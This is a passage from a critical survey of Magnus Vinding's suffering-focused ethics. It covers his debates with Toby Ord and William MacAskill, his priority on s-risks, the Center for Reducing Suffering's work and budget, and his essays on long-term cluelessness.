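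Ord imagines a joyful utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with piped music and potatoes. If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this loss, a conclusion Ord considers crazy. Vinding replies that words such as "threat" and "losing" lead readers to imagine disappointed people, although the example rules out disappointment. He would instead start with no world at all and choose between creating a blissful one and a perfectly untroubled one, and he sees nothing clearly wrong with creating the untroubled one. His version weakens Ord's example, but many people would still choose bliss, and his only answer to them is that contented people lack nothing.

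Ord's argument from continuity is a bigger problem for Vinding's own view. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with scalding water that cools gradually until it is only slightly uncomfortable. If no number of mild discomforts can outweigh one scalding, there seems to be a point at which a barely noticeable drop in temperature determines whether any number of the milder experiences can outweigh it.

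Vinding replies that two very similar pains may be impossible to rank, even though agony is clearly worse than any number of mild headaches. Or the experience itself may change abruptly, as a spring snaps when someone pulls it a little too far. A natural breaking point would be where the sufferer can no longer consent. He also objects that Ord rules out Vinding's view from the start by assuming that we can represent the badness of pain with ordinary numbers and add them up.

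He is right about the numbers, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Suppose for any group of people in pain, a large enough group in very slightly milder pain would be worse. If we repeat this step down the scale, some number of mild headaches will be worse than agony. To avoid this, Vinding must say that at some level a group's pain is so bad that no number of people in slightly milder pain would be worse. Saying that the two can't be ranked is only a gentler way to describe this result. He accepts something similar in the book, where he says that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any length of endurable suffering. He adds that in practice nobody can tell exactly where the line is, so we should stay well away from it.

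Ord considers his main argument to be that people trade suffering for happiness every day, for example by going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Vinding answers that exercise prevents the discomforts of being unfit, and that arriving late would be embarrassing. *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, a later blog post, quotes this reply and defends Ord. Vinding's explanation is too flexible, because anything people enjoy can be supposed to relieve some hidden craving. In his book, Vinding cites a psychological review which found that people have more techniques for escaping bad moods than for creating good ones. This suggests that escape is the stronger motive, but not that it is the only one. Still, these examples are weak objections to a view about extreme suffering, because running for a bus is not agony.

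Ord also claimed that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) had already criticised Ord's essay for making strong claims without caveats, and Vinding repeats Knutsson's list of academics with views similar to negative utilitarianism, including Thomas Metzinger and Clark Wolf. Several of them hold only a related view, but the list is enough to refute Ord's claim.

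### Would it be better to destroy the world?

The philosopher R. N. Smart objected that anyone who wants only to minimise suffering should want to destroy the world, since this would end all suffering. Vinding concedes part of this, accepting that his principle implies it would have been better if the world had never existed, but he blames the world for this rather than the principle. He also doubts that it would be absurd to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, given what some beings are going through.

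He nonetheless thinks it would be badly wrong to attempt such a thing, because the attempt would probably fail and leave a less stable and less compassionate world. It would also drive away the many people who would otherwise help prevent the worst futures. If humanity did disappear, another species or civilisation might take its place and cause more suffering. He adds that most suffering-focused philosophers also accept other duties. Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, thinks that no amount of bliss could justify the lifelong torture of one being, yet rejects even the painless destruction of life.

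Vinding points out that classical utilitarianism has an equally ugly implication, because in theory it would require us to kill everyone to make room for happier beings. This is a fair reply to a classical utilitarian such as Ord, but it won't reassure people who reject both views for making the choice of whether to kill everyone depend on a calculation. Mayerfeld gives them a better answer by treating the ban on killing as a separate duty.

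### MacAskill and very large futures

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that creating people with sufficiently happy lives makes the world better. One of his arguments concerns a woman who could conceive now and have a child with migraines, or wait and have a different child without them. If adding a happy person is neither good nor bad, each birth is as good as no birth, so the two births must be equally good. But waiting is clearly better, which is a serious problem for people who are neutral about all happy lives. Vinding can agree that waiting is better, because it means fewer migraines, but by the same reasoning having no child might be better still.

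He replied that August in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. He mainly objects that MacAskill doesn't ask whether the happiness of some can outweigh the extreme suffering of others. He argues that happy lives could be good without being able to make up for torment, and that a huge civilisation would probably contain a great deal of torment even if nearly everyone were happy. In the 2020 book, he imagines a population of 10^32 in which 99.999999 percent live extremely happy lives. The remaining 10^24 live in extreme suffering, and he asks whether anything could justify creating them. He calls this the "astronomical atrocity problem".

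Much of the example's force comes from the huge number of victims, but on Vinding's strict view that number hardly matters. A single tormented life among 10^32 happy ones would make that future worse than an empty universe. Many people who hesitate over 10^24 victims would accept one, so they would be looking for an acceptable ratio, as MacAskill's readers might. Vinding's question is still a good one for them, because anyone arguing for a vast future has to say how much suffering would be too much.

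### Worst-case futures before the end of suffering

The second half of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* turns to what people should do. Vinding gives priority to s-risks because, by his figures, space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever will. Even a one in a thousand chance of such a future would make the expected suffering more than ten thousand times Earth's total. He thinks the chance is not negligible, since it requires only that humans or their successors spread through space and care too little about suffering. Factory farming shows how little they may care.

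This is also his main reason for not putting Pearce's Abolitionist Project first. He compares the choice to collecting taxes. A government that wants revenue concentrates on the rich because they have most of the money, and he thinks people who want to prevent suffering should similarly concentrate on the worst futures.

Vinding agrees that life without suffering is possible in principle. He describes Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher with rare genetic mutations, who appears to feel no pain and reports never having been anxious or depressed. But he worries about removing the ability to suffer from humans, the only species that can deliberately reduce suffering, because some studies have found more empathy in people who have suffered, including adults with childhood trauma. The evidence for this worry is thin, since a correlation between trauma and empathy doesn't show that people who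 feel no pain would care less, and Cameron is reportedly very kind.

He also considers the objection that wiping out suffering would be the best way to stop it from spreading into space, as wiping out smallpox surely was for that disease. Vinding answers that suffering would be much harder to remove because it evolved to serve a purpose, while smallpox served none in the body. He adds that if governments were already fighting smallpox on Earth, a few extra volunteers might do more good by working on the neglected risk in space.

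The case for putting s-risks first depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Elsewhere Vinding dismisses "quantum immortality", the idea that everyone survives forever in some branch of the universe, partly because taking it seriously would mean acting on a tiny chance of something enormous. His argument about space is open to the same objection unless the chance is reasonably large and people today can change it. He argues for the first condition with some success, but the second is much harder to establish for events centuries away.

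He therefore gives only general practical advice, recommending research, cooperation with people who hold other values, and promoting concern for suffering. This differs from his 2016 advice to animal advocates. He still thinks widening the circle of beings people care about is promising, but he now fears it could backfire, because people who value animals may want to create more of them, including in the wild. He considers concern for suffering safer, since people who have it can change their plans as they learn more. He cites a large survey in which about a third of respondents chose minimising suffering as the main goal for a future civilisation. Much of the work may therefore be to help people act on values they already hold, though he says the best way to do this is still an open question.

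### *Reasoned Politics*

In a footnote to the 2020 book, Vinding suggested founding a political party that would aim to reduce suffering and base its policies on evidence. *Reasoned Politics* develops this approach. Vinding proposes that people first settle which moral aims politics should serve, then treat the choice of policies as an empirical question. His own aim is to relieve severe suffering in all sentient beings, and he uses research on political psychology and policy to work out what would help.

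Factory farming shows why the separation is useful. Two people may agree that it should end but disagree about whether to fund substitutes for meat or to change public attitudes. In 2020 Vinding considered it an open question which approach would do more to reduce factory farming. Evidence could settle that disagreement, but it could not persuade someone who thinks chickens don't matter. Separating the two disputes at least helps people see which one they are having. The division is less clear when the means raise moral questions, for example if the most effective policy would restrict people's liberty.

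The published praise for the book consists of endorsements rather than independent reviews, and two of the endorsers, Pearce and Mayerfeld, are among the thinkers who influenced Vinding most.

### Essays and *Compassionate Purpose*

Vinding has also published two essay collections, *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* and one about UFOs.

*Compassionate Purpose* came out in May 2026. Vinding wrote it because he thinks that burnout, guilt and paralysing uncertainty are among the biggest obstacles to reducing suffering, and that little had been written about how to deal with them. The book combines self-help with ethics. He draws on psychological research about self-compassion, motivation, habits and relationships, and treats personal development as a way of becoming better at helping others.

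The 2020 book was more ambivalent about well-being. He cited evidence that people in bad moods process information more carefully, and said that if altruists work best when discontented, "so be it". But he also expected people with fulfilling lives to usually be more effective at reducing suffering, and the new book builds on that expectation.

Judging by readers' comments, the book's most concrete advice is about sleep. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the draft chapter on healthy habits had turned a night owl into someone who kept a regular bedtime, was awake two hours longer each day and felt less sleepy. Another said that one of Vinding's earlier free books had led them to effective altruism and a full-time job trying to improve others' lives. These comments come from people who already like his work. Peter Singer wrote in a cover endorsement that the book "may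 change your life."

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* has had somewhat closer scrutiny. *Short Review on Part I*, a reader's post on the same forum, praises the book's "impressively long list of arguments and counter-arguments". The reviewer notes that Vinding relies on readers' intuitions about what suffering is, mostly using examples of extreme pain and despair, but doesn't consider this a problem for most of the book.

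## The Center for Reducing Suffering and the move to independent research

Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, the year the Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CRS aims to reduce severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. CLR already worked on s-risks, and CRS came closest to explaining the need for a second organisation in a 2022 appeal, which told donors that its "open-ended research programme" on how best to reduce suffering filled an important gap.

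CRS did not define the gap there, but CLR's research focus may indicate what it was. Jesse Clifton, who ran CLR for about five years, had written a long research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving AI. An open-ended programme left room for questions outside that agenda, such as whether suffering deserves priority at all and what that would mean for politics. It also suited Vinding, who had spent years arguing against putting AI first.

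Judging by their books, the founders divided the work loosely. Vinding wrote mostly about ethics and politics, though his 2020 book has a chapter on s-risks, while Baumann concentrated on s-risks. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) explains what s-risks are and outlines ways to avoid them. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, he had been a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and had researched cooperative AI at University College London.

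### What CRS does, and what it costs

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) gives away its books and essays and offers a free audio version of *Avoiding the Worst*. It runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks, meant to bring new researchers into the field, and opened applications for the second round in late 2025. Around the same time, it started a weekly newsletter. Its plans for 2026 included regular meet-ups and experiments with video.

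A handful of people did this work. An older staff page of the Center for Reducing Suffering lists Teo Ajantaival, a psychology graduate, as a researcher on the psychology behind suffering-focused views. By 2025 the team had shrunk to the two founders and Alistair Webster, who handled communications. Four more people joined late that year. Two of the writers who had influenced Vinding also have roles at the center. Simon Knutsson works part-time on texts for the website, and Brian Tomasik is an adviser.

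The money is correspondingly modest. The 2023 accounts of the Center for Reducing Suffering show what donors gave and where it went:

- Individual donors, its only source of funds, gave £102,550.
- CRS spent £110,760, of which 90 percent went on salaries.
- It carried £60,760 forward into 2024.

In late 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) wrote in a post for an annual fundraising week on the Effective Altruism Forum that its usual budget was about $125,000 a year, that it had $75,000 in reserve, and that it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025) set a target of $200,000. Half of that would keep the center's key staff, and the full amount would pay for the equivalent of three full-time people and a larger fellowship. Neither appeal reports how much donors had given.

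One reader of the forum post asked how seven people could manage on $200,000, a sum that some organisations pay a single employee. One of the founders replied that many of them worked part-time, so the team was equivalent to about five full-time posts. He added that pay was moderate and that he did not need a regular salary. The budget came to about $40,000 a post, before other costs. CRS could therefore do a lot with small donations, but only as long as people were willing to work for little or nothing.

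Vinding's own job was research and writing. CRS published his reply to Toby Ord in 2022, and he continued to write for its website until at least September 2024. That month, he argued that popular views in population ethics, the study of how to value possible future people, imply that preventing worst-case outcomes should be a priority. Most of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum between July 2023 and December 2024 were about UFOs or the possibility that aliens are nearby. In 2025 he finished a first draft of *Compassionate Purpose*, and CRS made publishing and promoting the book one of its aims for 2026.

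### The cluelessness objection

CRS can count its essays and fellows but not the catastrophes it has prevented. Clifton (2025), in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, announced that he was stepping down as executive director of that older organisation. He had come to believe that the problem was more basic than measurement, because we are clueless about the "sign" of work on s-risks, meaning that we cannot tell whether it raises or lowers the total suffering we should expect.

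Someone is clueless about an action when they cannot say whether it is more likely to help than to harm. In ordinary uncertainty, a doctor may still think a drug is a little more likely to help, which is a reason to prescribe it. Vinding's worry that promoting concern for animals could backfire is an example of cluelessness, because a campaign could have many unintended effects, good and bad, over thousands of years, and nobody knows how to add them up.

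Clifton had believed for six years that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world, and he described giving up that hope as a real loss. The three other members of CLR's conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that the low probability of s-risks makes it even harder to find actions that reliably help, but they thought the work should continue.

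The people who had studied the question most closely agreed, which is some evidence for their view. But they were four colleagues who worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. Clifton was also unsure how far the problem extended. He took a part-time post leading grants for animal welfare at Polaris Ventures, a grantmaking organisation, because he thought his overall moral views were more likely to support that work. He was not confident that the work avoided the problem of cluelessness.

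The objection challenges Vinding's case for putting s-risks first, which depends on people today being able to make them less likely. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (June 2025) and *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (August 2025), he says he is not convinced that we are clueless, but assumes for the sake of argument that we are and asks what would follow. He does not try to show that people today can make s-risks less likely.

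### The June essay: following the view that still gives advice

Clifton's colleague Anthony DiGiovanni had written that if his arguments about cluelessness were right, they would undermine our reason to work on the causes effective altruists favour. Vinding answers that this holds only for someone who gives all their weight to a single moral view. His argument concerns consequentialism, the view that the consequences of our actions are all that makes them right or wrong:

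1. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in a consequentialism that counts every consequence, however distant. They give the other 5 percent to a version that counts only the consequences we can realistically estimate and influence.
2. If we are clueless about the long term, the unrestricted version recommends nothing.
3. The restricted version still gives advice, because it leaves out whatever we are clueless about.
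4. The unrestricted version has no rival advice to offer, so this person has reason to follow the restricted one.

The exact percentages do not matter, since any share above zero gives the same result. Vinding offers two main reasons for giving the restricted version some weight. First, hardly anyone would refuse to help a being in agony, when they could easily do so, because they could not foresee the effects a thousand years later. Second, if "ought" implies "can", we have no duty to control consequences we cannot control.

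He illustrates the restriction with two simple models. In the first, the population grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*, while the weight given to each year shrinks exponentially, as *e*^(−*rt*). With his settings, 99 percent of the value we can influence falls within the next 700 years, which corresponds to a discount rate *r* of between about 0.7 and 0.95 percent a year. In the second, the population grows with the cube of time, as it might if a civilisation spread outwards from Earth. With a different discount rate, virtually all the value in this model falls within 10,000 years. He calls the outcome a kind of "medium-termism".

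Discounting is hard to reconcile with what Vinding has written elsewhere. At a rate of 0.8 percent, agony a thousand years from now would count for about one three-thousandth as much as the same agony today. Yet in his case against speciesism, he compared giving the same suffering different weights in different places to an arithmetic error, and it is hard to see why a difference in time would justify unequal weights if a difference in place does not. He has since clarified that his approach does not depend on discount rates, which were only a simple example of a restriction. That position is better, because we can hold that distant suffering is just as bad as suffering today and still deny that we are responsible for what we cannot influence.

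But without the discount rate, nothing determines where the boundary lies. Vinding accepts that this is an open problem and suggests that the boundary may vary by subject, much as astronomers can predict orbits much further ahead than forecasters can predict the weather. The choice matters a great deal in practice, because someone who looks a century ahead might work on factory farms, while someone who looks ten thousand years ahead might worry about how humans will settle space.

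A reader of Clifton's announcement reached a short time horizon without restricting moral concern. The reader thought that we can have only a negligible influence on astronomically good or bad futures, so the first hundred years or so capture nearly all of an action's effects. This avoids the trouble with discounting, but it assumes that the distant effects are small, which someone who accepts cluelessness says we do not know.

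The June essay is weakest as a defence of CRS's own priorities. If we are clueless about s-risks, they fall outside the restricted view by definition, except perhaps any that could arise soon enough for us to assess. Vinding may well have shown that we still have good reasons to prevent suffering despite our cluelessness, but those reasons favour causes whose results we can foresee. Clifton went in roughly that direction when he moved to animal welfare.

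### The August essay: what a compassionate person would do

In his later essay, Vinding proposes that readers who find no guidance in any form of consequentialism respond to suffering as a person of excellent character would. Such a person would avoid both cruelty and indifference, show deep compassion, act with integrity and actively help.

Vinding asks readers to imagine a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general could stop them at once but cannot say what the long-term effects would be, so the general's usual moral theories give no answer. A compassionate person would obviously end the torture. Vinding takes this as some support for an approach based on virtue, though he grants that it equally supports any other view that implies ending the torture. He recommends virtue as a fallback for when other theories fail. He also argues that if cluelessness about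 long-term effects means consequences give us no reason against becoming better people, it removes our most convenient excuse for not trying, contrary to the common fear that it would license callous behaviour.

His essay is less persuasive on effectiveness. He thinks it more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10, even if we have no idea which choice leads to less suffering in the end. Most people would agree, but saving the 1,000 is more virtuous because it spares more animals, and that is a judgement about foreseeable consequences. The appeal to character therefore seems to restate the restricted view from June. Vinding anticipates this objection and replies that the two could recommend the same acts for different reasons, since one is about results and the other is partly about what kind of person to be. That is a real difference in theory, but it gives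 no extra help to someone deciding what to do.

He also says it is more virtuous to give to a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering than to one picked at random. CRS would do badly by that test, because it tries to prevent disasters that have never happened and so cannot have a record of preventing them. A compassionate person might still support its research, but Vinding's examples all involve victims we can identify and a remedy we know will work, at least in the short run.

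Neither essay has had much public scrutiny. Vinding posted both on the Effective Altruism Forum, where by May 2026 the June essay had drawn four comments and the August essay none. In other discussions there, he has objected to an assumption he sees behind the cluelessness argument, that altruism must either count every consequence until the end of time or lose its point. He says people care for those they love without knowing the long-run effects, and can care for strangers in the same way. This is his most persuasive answer to anyone tempted to give up on helping others, but it doesn't settle which strangers to help first, and CRS was founded on a definite answer to that question.

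### Leaving CRS

Vinding writes on *About*, the biographical page of his website, that he decided in 2026 to leave CRS and pursue independent research, and he links to a post explaining the decision. He doesn't give the month there. CRS held a question-and-answer session with him about *Compassionate Purpose* on 12 May 2026 and still listed him on its team page in July, so he may have left in the second half of the year, or CRS may have been slow to update the page. Vinding's reasons can't be inferred from Clifton's reasons for stepping down, because in his 2025 essays Vinding was still sceptical of the claim that had changed Clifton's mind.
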